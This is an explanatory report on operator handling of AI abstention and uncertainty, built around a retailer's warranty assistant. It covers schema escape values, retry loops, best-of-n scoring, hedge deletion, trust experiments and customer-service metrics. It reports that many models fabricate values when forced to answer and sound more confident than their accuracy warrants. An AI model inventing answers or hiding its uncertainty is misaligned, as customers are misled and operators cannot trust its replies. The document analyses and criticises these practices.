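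A valid record can also be badly wrong. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on extracting data from documents such as contracts and company filings. In one category, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the models passed only 12.5% of the accuracy checks.

The retailer can at least see from a crash that something has gone wrong, whereas a made-up "negative" looks like any other entry. But the retailer can get valid records without made-up values. In Usman's main test, GPT-5.5 produced no fabrications and no broken records when given escape values.

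### Repairing the schema

The retailer can keep all three fields required and change what they accept:

```json
"customer_sentiment": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative", "insufficient_evidence"],
  "description": "Use insufficient_evidence if the customer's words are missing or unclear."
},
"main_complaints": {
  "type": ["array", "null"],
  "items": {"type": "string"}
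},
"representative_quote": {
  "type": ["string", "null"]
}
```

Each record still has the same fields, so the retailer's software can read it without retries. This also works with OpenAI's system, which makes operators mark every field as required but lets them allow null. Removing `minItems` allows an empty list of complaints, which means the customer had none, while null means the model couldn't determine whether there were any. The dashboard must also preserve such distinctions, because counting "insufficient_evidence" as "neutral" would undo the repair.

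An escape value prevents fabrication in only some models. In the social media test, it worked for GPT-5.5 and nearly always for Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B still fabricated in about 60% of records, and Sonnet 4.6 and the other eight open models did so in at least 90%. Usman suggests an automatic check that flags any required closed list without an escape value. That would have caught the cases where GPT-5.5 fabricated, but many of the other models fabricated even when the list had an escape value.

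For such models, the retailer should let ordinary code decide as much as possible. If a ticket has no transcript, the code can enter "insufficient_evidence" without calling the model. Otherwise, it can check that the quotation appears word for word in the transcript. These checks won't catch an unsupported "negative" when a transcript exists but the customer's mood is unclear, so the retailer may need a different model for that field.

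Tests of the schema should include tickets with missing information. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, gives credit for a correct null. It treats inventing a value for a blank field as the typical failure on crowded forms. Ferguson and colleagues separate invented values from omissions, where the model leaves out a value the document contains. The retailer should count both, because a model could avoid every fabrication by entering "insufficient_evidence" for every call.

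## Regenerating until the model answers

An operator can let a model abstain and still keep customers from seeing it do so. The retailer's code can discard each abstention it detects and resend the question, to the same model or a different one, until a reply contains an answer. The warranty text doesn't mention door seals, so a "yes" on the fifth attempt is still a guess.

### What the software offers

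The parts for such a loop are easy to find. LLPhant's *Guardrails* describes a PHP library that checks each reply and then passes it on, retries the call, blocks the reply or hands it to the operator's own code. One of the library's checks is a "no fallback" detector, which appears to look for stock non-answers. The example blocks replies that fail this check and retries only for broken JSON, but an operator could make the detector trigger retries by changing one setting.

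Other libraries can retry when a reply fails any check the operator writes. Guardrails AI can send the failed reply back to the model with an error message, and the operator sets the number of retries. guardflow, a small Rust library, uses the same pattern under the name "retry-until-valid". Their examples cover toxic language, personal data and length, but not abstention.

Detectors for non-answers also exist, but as monitoring tools. Arize has one that flags replies such as "I don't have that information", and Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates* include one called "Failure to Answer". Switching to another model is also a standard feature, but Braintrust's *Fallback* defines it as a response to a failed request, such as one that timed out.

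This shows that an operator could build the loop in an afternoon, but there seems to be no published count of products that retry abstentions. Some may do so by accident, because code that retries until it receives valid JSON would also discard honest refusals in prose, like those Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in Usman's tests.

The detector affects which replies the loop discards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two detectors on replies from 12 versions of small open models. A language model classified about 20% of the replies as abstentions. A search for abstention phrases in the first sentence missed more than a third of these, and for three of the four model families it missed nearly all of them. A broad classifier flags too many replies. Arize's, for example, also flags safety refusals, so an operator who used it to trigger retries would give the model several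 chances to comply with a harmful request.

How often the loop runs depends heavily on the model. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on Arctic science and measured how often each abstained when the correct answer was among the options. The rate was 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, about 6% for the Gemini models and 36% to 48% for the Claude models. The same retry code would therefore do almost nothing in one product and replace over a third of the replies in another.

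### The arithmetic of retrying

An invented example shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose customers ask an assistant 100 questions. It always answers the 60 easy ones and is right 95% of the time. On the 40 hard ones, each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being wrong and a 70% chance of abstaining. The table shows the expected results if the code retries abstentions up to a limit.

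| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 15% |
| 2 | 63.8 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 21% |
| 3 | 65.8 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 24% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 28.9 | 1.1 | 29% |
| No limit | 70.3 | 29.7 | 0 | 30% |

The loop raises accuracy over all questions from 61% to 70% but nearly triples the number of errors, which anyone who tracks only accuracy would miss. It turns 28 abstentions into about 9 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if an error does less than half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

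The retailer estimated earlier that a correct answer saves it £5 and a wrong one costs it £15. On those estimates, one draw per question is worth £140 more than sending all 100 customers to the service desk. Retrying without a limit is worth £93 less than sending them all there, and needs about 193 model calls instead of 100.

More generally, let $r$ be the chance that a draw is right, $w$ the chance that it is wrong and $a$ the chance that it abstains. If the draws are independent, the chance of a right answer within $k$ attempts is

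$$\frac{r}{r+w}\,(1-a^k).$$

More attempts produce more answers but don't make them more accurate. Each answer to a hard question has the same chance of being right, $r/(r+w)$, which is one third here. Retrying is worthwhile when that fraction exceeds the answer threshold $t$.

Retrying can help. If a model is right on half its attempts and abstains on the other half, a loop with no retry limit always ends with the right answer. But if the model abstains on 99% of attempts and is wrong on the rest, the same loop always ends with a wrong answer, after 100 attempts on average.

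Real questions differ more than these two groups do. The ones that take the most attempts are probably the ones the model knows least about, so late answers may well be worse than early ones. The attempts may not be comparable either. If the operator has turned off randomness, the model will give much the same reply each time unless the code changes the prompt, as Guardrails AI's error message does. A message that the last reply "says you don't know, which is not allowed" would in effect ban abstention, but only on questions where the model had just abstained.

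### How accurate withheld answers are

Whether a retry is worthwhile in a real product depends on how often the model is right about questions it has declined. Several experiments have measured this by asking again and requiring an answer. The last column gives, for each result, the highest error penalty at which the forced answers would still be worth giving.

| Model | Type of question | Forced answers that were right | Highest error penalty |
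|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Short facts (SimpleQA) | 9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts, with retrieved documents | 10.9% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, with retrieved documents | 12.9% | 0.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Trivia | 32% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Four-option multiple choice | 36% to about 60% | 0.56 to 1.5 |

The two Qwen results come from *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. Park, Cho and Lee trained each model to search Wikipedia and then either answer from the documents it found or reply "unknown". When the models answered instead of replying "unknown", Qwen3-8B was right 53.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 47.7%. Qwen3-8B's forced answers were right 4.5% to 20.7% of the time across seven test sets. Answers had to match a reference answer exactly, which lowers all these figures somewhat but can hardly explain a fivefold gap.

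OLMo's abstentions were much less selective. When Moon told it to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", it abstained on almost all of 500 questions. About a third of the answers it withheld were right.

GPT-4o is the largest of these models for which a similar comparison exists, though the figure has to be inferred. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, it answered 637 of 1,000 questions correctly when it had to choose one of four options. When it could also decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined 566. When forced to answer those 566, it must have got at least 203 (36%) right, even if it was right about all 434 of the others. Random guessing would give 25%. If it was right about only 300 of the 434 both times, the figure is 60%.

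In the version with an opt-out, GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one, and that "It's better to be safe than sorry." Short factual questions are also much harder to answer by guessing than multiple-choice ones. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini may therefore come from the prompts and the questions as much as from the models, so an operator has to measure its own figure rather than use one from this table.

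These are also forced answers, which differ slightly from what a retry loop produces. A simple loop keeps the original prompt and resamples until the model answers. Those answers could be better than forced ones if the model sometimes recalls a fact it usually misses. No one seems to have measured this directly. A researcher could easily do so by drawing ten replies per question and comparing the first answer that follows an abstention with the answer the model gives when forced.

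### What the discarded replies could have told the operator

A retry loop discards the model's abstentions, which are evidence of its uncertainty. In the invented example, answers given on the first attempt are right 85% of the time (61 out of 72), but those given on later attempts are right only 33% of the time, because the model abstains only on hard questions. The customer can't tell the two apart, since both appear as the same plain statement. This damages only delivered calibration, and an operator can undo the damage by keeping the count of attempts. Guardrails AI already logs failed checks in a history that the operator's code can read.

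Pan and colleagues used the same signal deliberately to estimate a model's doubt about a question. They asked the model the question 100 times and took the share of replies that abstained, then measured how well that share separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, the results had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on the Refusal Index, which suggests that the index captures much the same ability with less computation.

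Disagreement among the answers is informative too. The best-known measure of it is *semantic entropy*, which Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, explain with a question about the capital of Canada. The operator samples several answers and uses a second model to group those that imply each other, so that different wordings of one answer count as the same. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the semantic entropy is

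$$-\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

Suppose the four samples are "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". They form three groups with shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all four samples are wordings of "Ottawa", they form one group and the entropy is zero. An operator should count abstentions separately, because four abstentions would also have zero entropy.

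Semantic entropy is a useful but unreliable warning of wrong answers, partly because models can be consistently wrong. On three sets of questions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three small open models. On one set, LLaMA3-8B gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. Li and colleagues partly fixed this by training models to vary their answers more, which raised the AUROC in most cases, to 0.84 at best.

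Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that samples from one model aren't independent. Several of them may repeat the same memorised mistake. Disagreement among samples is therefore good evidence of uncertainty, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is true.

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested abstains when two answers disagree. A retry loop may also generate two responses but show the user only the second, which hides the doubt expressed in the first.

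### Choosing the best of several replies

Some operators may generate several replies at once and have a scoring model pick one, a method called *best-of-n selection*. This can suppress abstention even without an explicit rule against it. If the scoring model rates any answer above "I don't know", the customer sees an abstention only when all $n$ replies are abstentions.

If such a scorer can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, ten draws on each of the 40 hard questions in the example would yield about 13 right answers, 26 wrong ones and 1 abstention, the same as a retry loop that allows ten attempts. The result would be worse if the scorer preferred confident wording and the wrong answers sounded more confident.

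Best-of-n selection is limited by how well the scorer ranks the replies. An ideal scorer would rank right answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last, and would do far better with the same replies. For about 26 of the 40 questions, at least one of the ten draws is right, and the ideal scorer would select a right one. For nearly all of the other 14, it would return an abstention.

There is little direct evidence on how real scorers treat abstentions. A scorer using the WildBench rubric, for example, might choose a fabrication over an honest "I don't know".

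Moon offers indirect evidence. *Preference tuning*, which trains a model to give the kind of reply that judges preferred, increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four model families. The probability that the models assigned to their chosen option rose by about nine percentage points relative to their accuracy, which barely changed. A scorer trained on similar preferences might also favour certainty. But the experiment measured probabilities, not wording, and after rescaling of each version's probabilities, the models were about as well calibrated after preference tuning as before it. An operator can learn more by giving its scorer twenty pairs of replies, each with an honest abstention and a fluent fabrication, and counting how often the fabrication scores higher.

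### When a retry is worth making

The argument for retrying depends on the model abstaining unnecessarily, as GPT-4o often did under its cautious prompt. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence, corrected for overconfidence, was about 77%, so it withheld many answers that would probably have been right.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar effect on questions with two possible answers. When the "Unknown" option was removed, models that had chosen it answered correctly about 66% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so this is the accuracy expected if they could answer roughly a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. The models' explanations for abstaining nearly always classed the question as unanswerable rather than citing a lack of knowledge. A model's explanation of its abstention is therefore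 a poor guide to whether a retry would help.

Other evidence suggests that needless abstention is uncommon. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that on most of its question sets, models were nearly always right to abstain when they did. However, it tested older models and focuses on questions without a good answer, which give models fewer chances to abstain needlessly. If an operator finds many needless abstentions, an overcautious prompt may well be the cause. Rewording the prompt is cheaper than resampling and doesn't hide the remaining abstentions.

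A second attempt is much easier to justify if the model has something it lacked the first time. Huang distinguishes between giving a model new evidence and sampling it again. A newly retrieved passage can answer a question about an unfamiliar event, while more samples can only show that the model is unsure. An abstention is a sensible trigger for such a search, as *Cross-Agent Learning Signals* also proposes. In one of its experiments, the model had abstained even though its documents contained the answer. The researchers kept that model fixed and gave it documents found by more fully trained versions of the searcher. It then abstained less and answered more questions correctly.

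Retrieval may make a model worse at abstaining when it should if the search returns pages that don't help. Pan and colleagues tested five open models. The average Refusal Index was 0.48 and 0.56 on the two sets where the true answer was available in the material or from training, but only 0.24 where documents contradicted each other and 0.32 where they lacked the answer. The second prompt therefore needs to allow abstention, as the first did.

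A verifier, which separately checks whether an answer is right, can also make a second attempt worthwhile. In Moon's test, each model was forced to answer, then judged in a fresh conversation whether that answer was correct. The system returned the answer only if the estimated probability that it was correct was above a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the system answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. When told to reply with an answer or "I abstain", the same models had answered only 7% and were right on 82% of those. The check therefore recovered many useful answers, but Moon had adjusted the probabilities using the correct answers to similar questions. When the adjustment was made on one trivia set and applied to another, the system did worse at a threshold of 75% than if it had always abstained.

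AWS describes a loop for its own automated checks in which the model uses the verifier's feedback to rewrite any reply that fails. If the reply failed because the question is ambiguous, the assistant asks the user to clarify. The system then checks the new reply too. Unlike a loop that accepts any answer, this one can end with a question to the user.

Calling a different model isn't the same as resampling, because a different model can also add new knowledge. This helps only if the second model is more accurate on the questions the first one declined, which the retailer can test using questions with known answers. A model that never abstains will end the loop whether or not it is more accurate. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, for example, never abstained on the Arctic questions that had a correct option.

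When the model abstains on the question about the cracked door seal, the retailer's code could search the manufacturer's manual and ask the model once more, including any relevant passage. If the manual doesn't mention seals either, the code should send the customer the second abstention with the service desk's number.

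## What removing hedges does to calibration and to users' trust

The retailer could also keep the model's first answer and delete only the words that mark it as uncertain. "It's probably covered" would become "It's covered." The harm depends on how much the customer could learn from "probably." If a model hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, the customer can't use the hedges to tell them apart, and loses nothing when a filter deletes them.

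### How much a spontaneous hedge tells the reader

Sadi and colleagues measured this by having five open models answer factual questions with and without the key name. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies. Raters sorted the spontaneous wording of each answer into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely").

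Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and the rest 40.2%. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts, to within an answer or two:

| | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 200 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 969 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All answers, with hedges deleted | 1,169 | 518 | 44.3% |

The hedges let a reader pick out 200 answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. Removing them leaves 1,169 similar statements, 44% of them wrong, and the reader can no longer find those 200.

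However, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge to delete, which is why the AUROC was only 0.56. If you pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, only the right one does in 8%, and hedging doesn't distinguish them in the other 70%. Counting those ties as half gives 0.57, and the three-level scale gives the published 0.56. The hedges also make little difference to the Brier score. A reader who knew both error rates and adjusted their confidence to match would score 0.239 with the hedges and 0.247 without them, a difference of about 3%.

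Even a weak signal can be valuable if it changes what the reader does. Suppose relying on a right answer earns one point and relying on a wrong one loses one. A reader who relies only on the unhedged answers earns 579 − 390 = 189 points. After a filter deletes the hedges, the reader can only rely on everything, which earns 651 − 518 = 133, so the filter has destroyed 30% of the value. But if an error costs less than about 0.56 points, the reader should rely on the hedged answers too, and if it costs more than about 1.5, even the unhedged ones aren't worth relying on. Outside that range the hedges make no difference to a sensible reader. (The range would be different for a shop, because most of its questions are easier than these.)

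The system prompt asked the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The raters at first agreed only moderately when scoring the wording, but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super, and the experiment included no proprietary models, so an operator needs figures for the model it deploys.

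The three-level scale records how unsure an answer sounds, but not whether it explains why. When the key name was missing, a model that answered had to guess which person or team the question meant. Readers could have corrected the guess if the model had pointed it out, but only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. Wrong answers to these questions were hedged more often than other wrong answers (27.3% against 22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

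An operator who deletes routine hedges from models like these therefore loses little. But a filter that deletes every expression of uncertainty also removes the few that state the assumptions behind a reply, which the customer can't learn from the rest of it.

### Asking for a confidence figure instead

An operator can replace a model's spontaneous hedges by asking it for probabilities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. They separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. Over 554 placements, 53% of them correct, the model gave its chosen piece an average probability of 55%, with an expected calibration error of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65. Its token probabilities for the same choices averaged 97%, with a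 calibration error of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.64. The probabilities it gave when asked were therefore much closer to its actual accuracy, but not noticeably better at separating correct choices from mistakes.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published confidence measures for factual questions, including semantic entropy, and found that most had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. That is clearly better than 0.56, though the questions and models differ.

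Models' confidence still separates correct answers from errors too poorly for abstention to remove most errors without losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

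They therefore recommend hedging instead of abstaining. The model gives its answer in wording that reflects how likely it would be to give the same answer if asked again. This keeps the correct answers that abstention would withhold, but it can't flag errors the model makes consistently. If an operator forbids hedging as well as abstaining, the model can't use this alternative either.

Stated confidence can also be badly wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had got 14 right. Both results come from older models. Trent Cash, who led the sketch experiment, still recommends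 asking chatbots how confident they are, because a report of low confidence is a useful warning.

### Whether hedges help people reject wrong answers

People do respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
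| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 68% isn't. A filter that replaced the first phrase with the third could make users rely much more on an answer that was no more likely to be right.

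*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied more on strong wording than on weak or moderate wording in every language tested. They saw a geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose between using the reply and looking the answer up later.

However, a hedge doesn't help people if it makes them distrust right and wrong answers equally. To test whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the model's choice of piece. The model had picked the wrong piece about 64% of the time. These participants couldn't see the piece, and the table leaves out a further group that could.

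| Model's message | Accepted wrong choices | Accepted right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong choices only | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |

Participants who saw the original message couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points more than the description did, and reduced acceptance of right ones only slightly. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges, and deployed products don't have those answers.

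The last row is closer to what an operator could build. The code added a hedge whenever the model's probabilities were spread widely enough across the pieces. Of the 42 hedged choices, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the overall error rate of 64%. When a correct choice was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Overall, these hedges did not significantly improve decisions compared with the description alone, and may have made them worse.

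This result shows the effect of nearly random hedges more than the effect of a model's uncertainty in general, because GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, on the exchanges in this part of the study. A better confidence signal might help. The description expressed no doubt, yet it reduced acceptance of wrong choices as much as the ideal hedges did. It gave participants something to compare with their own request.

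In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. When the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, and that wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and they told right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Deleting such wording would leave readers about as overconfident as they were with the default explanations.

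The same experiments give operators a reason to keep replies short. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A retailer that shortens its assistant's replies may therefore reduce unwarranted trust, as long as it keeps the expressions of doubt.

The phrasing of a hedge may matter too. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), earlier experiments found that a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, and that uncertainty cues made people more likely to check for themselves.

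### Effects on trust and satisfaction

Operators are right that showing uncertainty can make a product less appealing. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people in the United States, using answers from Google's AI search on topics such as vaccines and inflation. In one condition, coloured highlighting showed where the AI was more or less confident. Participants trusted the highlighted answers less and were less willing to share them than the same answers without highlighting. They also spent less time evaluating the highlighted answers, which suggests that showing uncertainty may not encourage careful checking.

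In Li and Aral's experiment, participants saw either low-confidence highlighting alone or a mixture of low- and high-confidence highlighting, and the mixture lowered trust less. Li and Aral conclude that both kinds lower trust, but no one saw only high-confidence highlighting, so the experiment can't show that it would lower trust by itself. The experiment also measured how much people trusted the answers, but didn't test whether they trusted accurate answers more than inaccurate ones.

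*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, found a smaller effect. It showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the reply.

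Signs of high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was right made a difference of almost the same size, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad, even when the bad advice was to water a snake plant every day.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right, after which the kind of indicator a participant had seen no longer mattered. This is weak evidence against indicators, because someone who knows the correct answer doesn't need an estimate of how likely it is. On average, though, trust fell more among people who had seen high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low-confidence ones (0.41 points). Operators who make an assistant sound certain can therefore lose some trust later, when customers discover a mistake.

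Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence signs without regard to whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether accurate signs help. Participants also had no decision to make. The effects may also have been small because people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Of the eight people interviewed, all under 30, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

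In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes. But asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways of checking an answer. More people looked for information elsewhere or read the chatbot's sources. Operators may therefore help customers judge a reply better by linking to the warranty text than by printing "85% confident" under the reply.

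Showing uncertainty can also increase trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was, and all six raised average trust in the model compared with the plain version. Trust rose among people who had at first doubted the answer and fell among those who had believed it, especially when the scores marked individual phrases. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works, because a good display should make some people more trusting and others less.

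Users' immediate satisfaction is lower with abstentions than with hedges. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 prewritten replies each. Some replies were correct and some were made up. Most participants also saw two or four abstentions, which the researchers call refusals, that said "I am unable to answer that question." People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with made-up ones, and least with abstentions, although they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

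Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained abstentions at about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two abstentions. With four, it rose only to 1.4, and that increase could have been due to chance. Abstaining also didn't lead participants to consider the model's other answers more accurate.

Participants' overall ratings of the assistant were about the same whether it abstained on none, two or four of the questions, even though they rated individual abstentions lower. An operator who looks only at the rating of each reply would miss this. People with a strong desire for definite answers did prefer an assistant that always answered, but they were also worse at distinguishing made-up answers from correct ones. Nobody in the experiment suffered the consequences of a made-up answer, as a customer would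 after ordering a part the warranty doesn't cover. The abstentions also didn't tell people where else to ask, so a reply that names the service desk might score better.

### The case against hedging too much

If every reply ends with "I may be mistaken, so please check", the warning may be honest, but it doesn't help a customer decide which replies to check. Yona and colleagues point out that such uniform hedging can match a model's overall error rate and still give no information about any single answer. Customers who see repeated warnings may also learn to skip the one that matters.

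A hedge on a correct answer can also lead the customer to reject good advice, as participants in the puzzle experiment did, or to ring the service desk unnecessarily. If customers always ring when they see a hedge, then on the retailer's earlier estimates (£5 saved by a right answer, £15 lost to a wrong one), hedging a group of answers saves money only if more than a quarter of them are wrong. Hedging answers that have a 98% chance of being right would therefore lose money on average.

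Hedges also let a model avoid giving a definite answer. "Your door seal may be covered, depending on the circumstances" can't be wrong, but the customer learns nothing from it. This is arguably worse than an abstention, because it looks like an answer and an operator may count it as one when calculating coverage. A retailer that bans such replies improves its assistant's honesty as well as its tone.

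### Which hedges to keep

These objections are a reason to edit hedges, and they don't justify deleting them all. A useful hedge names what is uncertain, appears next to the claim it concerns and gives the customer a way to act on it. Suppose the model drafts this reply:

> As an AI, I can make mistakes, but I think your warranty probably covers the door seal because it covers parts for two years, though this may vary.

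A filter that deletes the uncertain wording would leave "Your warranty covers the door seal, as it covers parts for two years." A better edit would be:

> The warranty covers parts for two years, but it doesn't say whether a door seal counts as a part. It's worth checking with the service desk before you order one.

This version is about as long as the draft and sounds more confident, because it states the first fact without a hedge. The doubt now applies only to the seal, and the customer knows what to ask.

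Current models have difficulty placing doubt this precisely. *HoT* (2025) describes a test in which a second model rated the confidence of highlighted phrases in 240 answers. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the phrases in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones, but it still rated 73% of the phrases in wrong answers as high-confidence. The method is therefore better suited to choosing which claims to check than to confirming that the rest are correct.

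The retailer could put the rule in its system prompt:

> Leave out general disclaimers. State plainly what the product text supports. If a claim is uncertain, say which one and why, and tell the customer how to check it.

The operator could then repeat the count from the start of this section on a few hundred of its assistant's replies, sorting them by whether they contain a hedge and whether they are wrong. If the hedged replies are wrong no more often than the others, the hedges are still boilerplate. If they are wrong much more often, deleting the hedges would remove a useful warning.

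Code that searches for hedging words can't apply this rule, partly because many of those words don't express doubt. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* explains that the linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that everyday concepts have vague boundaries, which hedges can make more or less vague. "Delivery usually takes three days" describes how delivery times vary, and a model can be certain that it's true. If a filter deletes "usually", the sentence becomes a false promise to a customer whose parcel takes five days.

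## Business measures and fine-tuning that punish or reward abstention

Most customer-service measures depend on what the customer does during the conversation or soon after it, so they can miss errors that customers discover later. A customer who reads "Delivery takes three days" has no reason to complain until the fourth day, and by then the retailer's dashboard has probably counted the chat as a success. If these measures are also used to select conversations for training, they can change the model's weights as well as the next system prompt.

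### How the usual measures score an honest hand-off

Products define these measures differently, but they generally work like this:

| Measure | What it counts | Wrong answer that nobody challenges | Honest hand-off to the service desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations that end without a human agent | Success | Failure |
| Resolution rate | Conversations where the customer confirms the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more | Success | Failure |
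| Fallback rate | Conversations where the assistant says it can't answer | No effect | Failure |
| Per-resolution price | A fee to the vendor for each resolved conversation | Vendor earns the fee | Vendor earns nothing |
| Thumbs-down rate | Replies that customers mark as unhelpful | Usually no effect | Sometimes a thumbs-down |

Each of these has a sensible purpose. The retailer can use the containment rate to work out how many agents it needs. A per-resolution price is fairer than a price per message, because the vendor earns nothing from a chat that doesn't resolve the customer's problem. If the fallback log records fifty unanswered questions a week about door seals, the retailer knows to add a sentence about them to its warranty text. A rule against "I don't know" keeps those questions out of the log, but the warranty text still lacks the answer.

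These measures count customers who say nothing as satisfied. The containment rate even counts a customer who gives up as a success. Thumbs-down ratings let customers object, but only to errors they notice, and some customers will mark down a correct reply because they dislike the answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were less satisfied with abstentions than with made-up answers.

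One error can count as two successes. Suppose the assistant wrongly says that the warranty covers the door seal, and the customer comes back a month later to ask why the retailer rejected the claim. The dashboard records this as a new conversation, and the assistant may well handle that one too without transferring the customer to a human agent.

### One week's dashboard, scored twice

In this invented example, the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a week, and the vendor charges 80p per resolution. In week 1 the assistant can abstain and pass the customer to an agent. Before week 2 the retailer adds "Always give a definite answer" to the system prompt.

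| Dashboard | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and resolution rate | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Fallback rate | 24% | 4% |
| Thumbs-down rate | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Vendor's fee | £596 | £724 |

The retailer pays the vendor £128 more but sends far fewer customers to its agents, so a manager would probably keep the new instruction. The next table shows what happened in those conversations, assuming that a quarter of the customers who got a wrong answer noticed and asked for an agent. All of those who noticed clicked thumbs-down, as did a quarter of the customers the assistant had honestly handed off.

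| Outcome | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 700 | 740 |
| Wrong answer, unnoticed | 45 | 165 |
| Wrong answer, noticed | 15 | 55 |
| Honest hand-off | 240 | 40 |
| Score with an error penalty of 3 | 520 | 80 |

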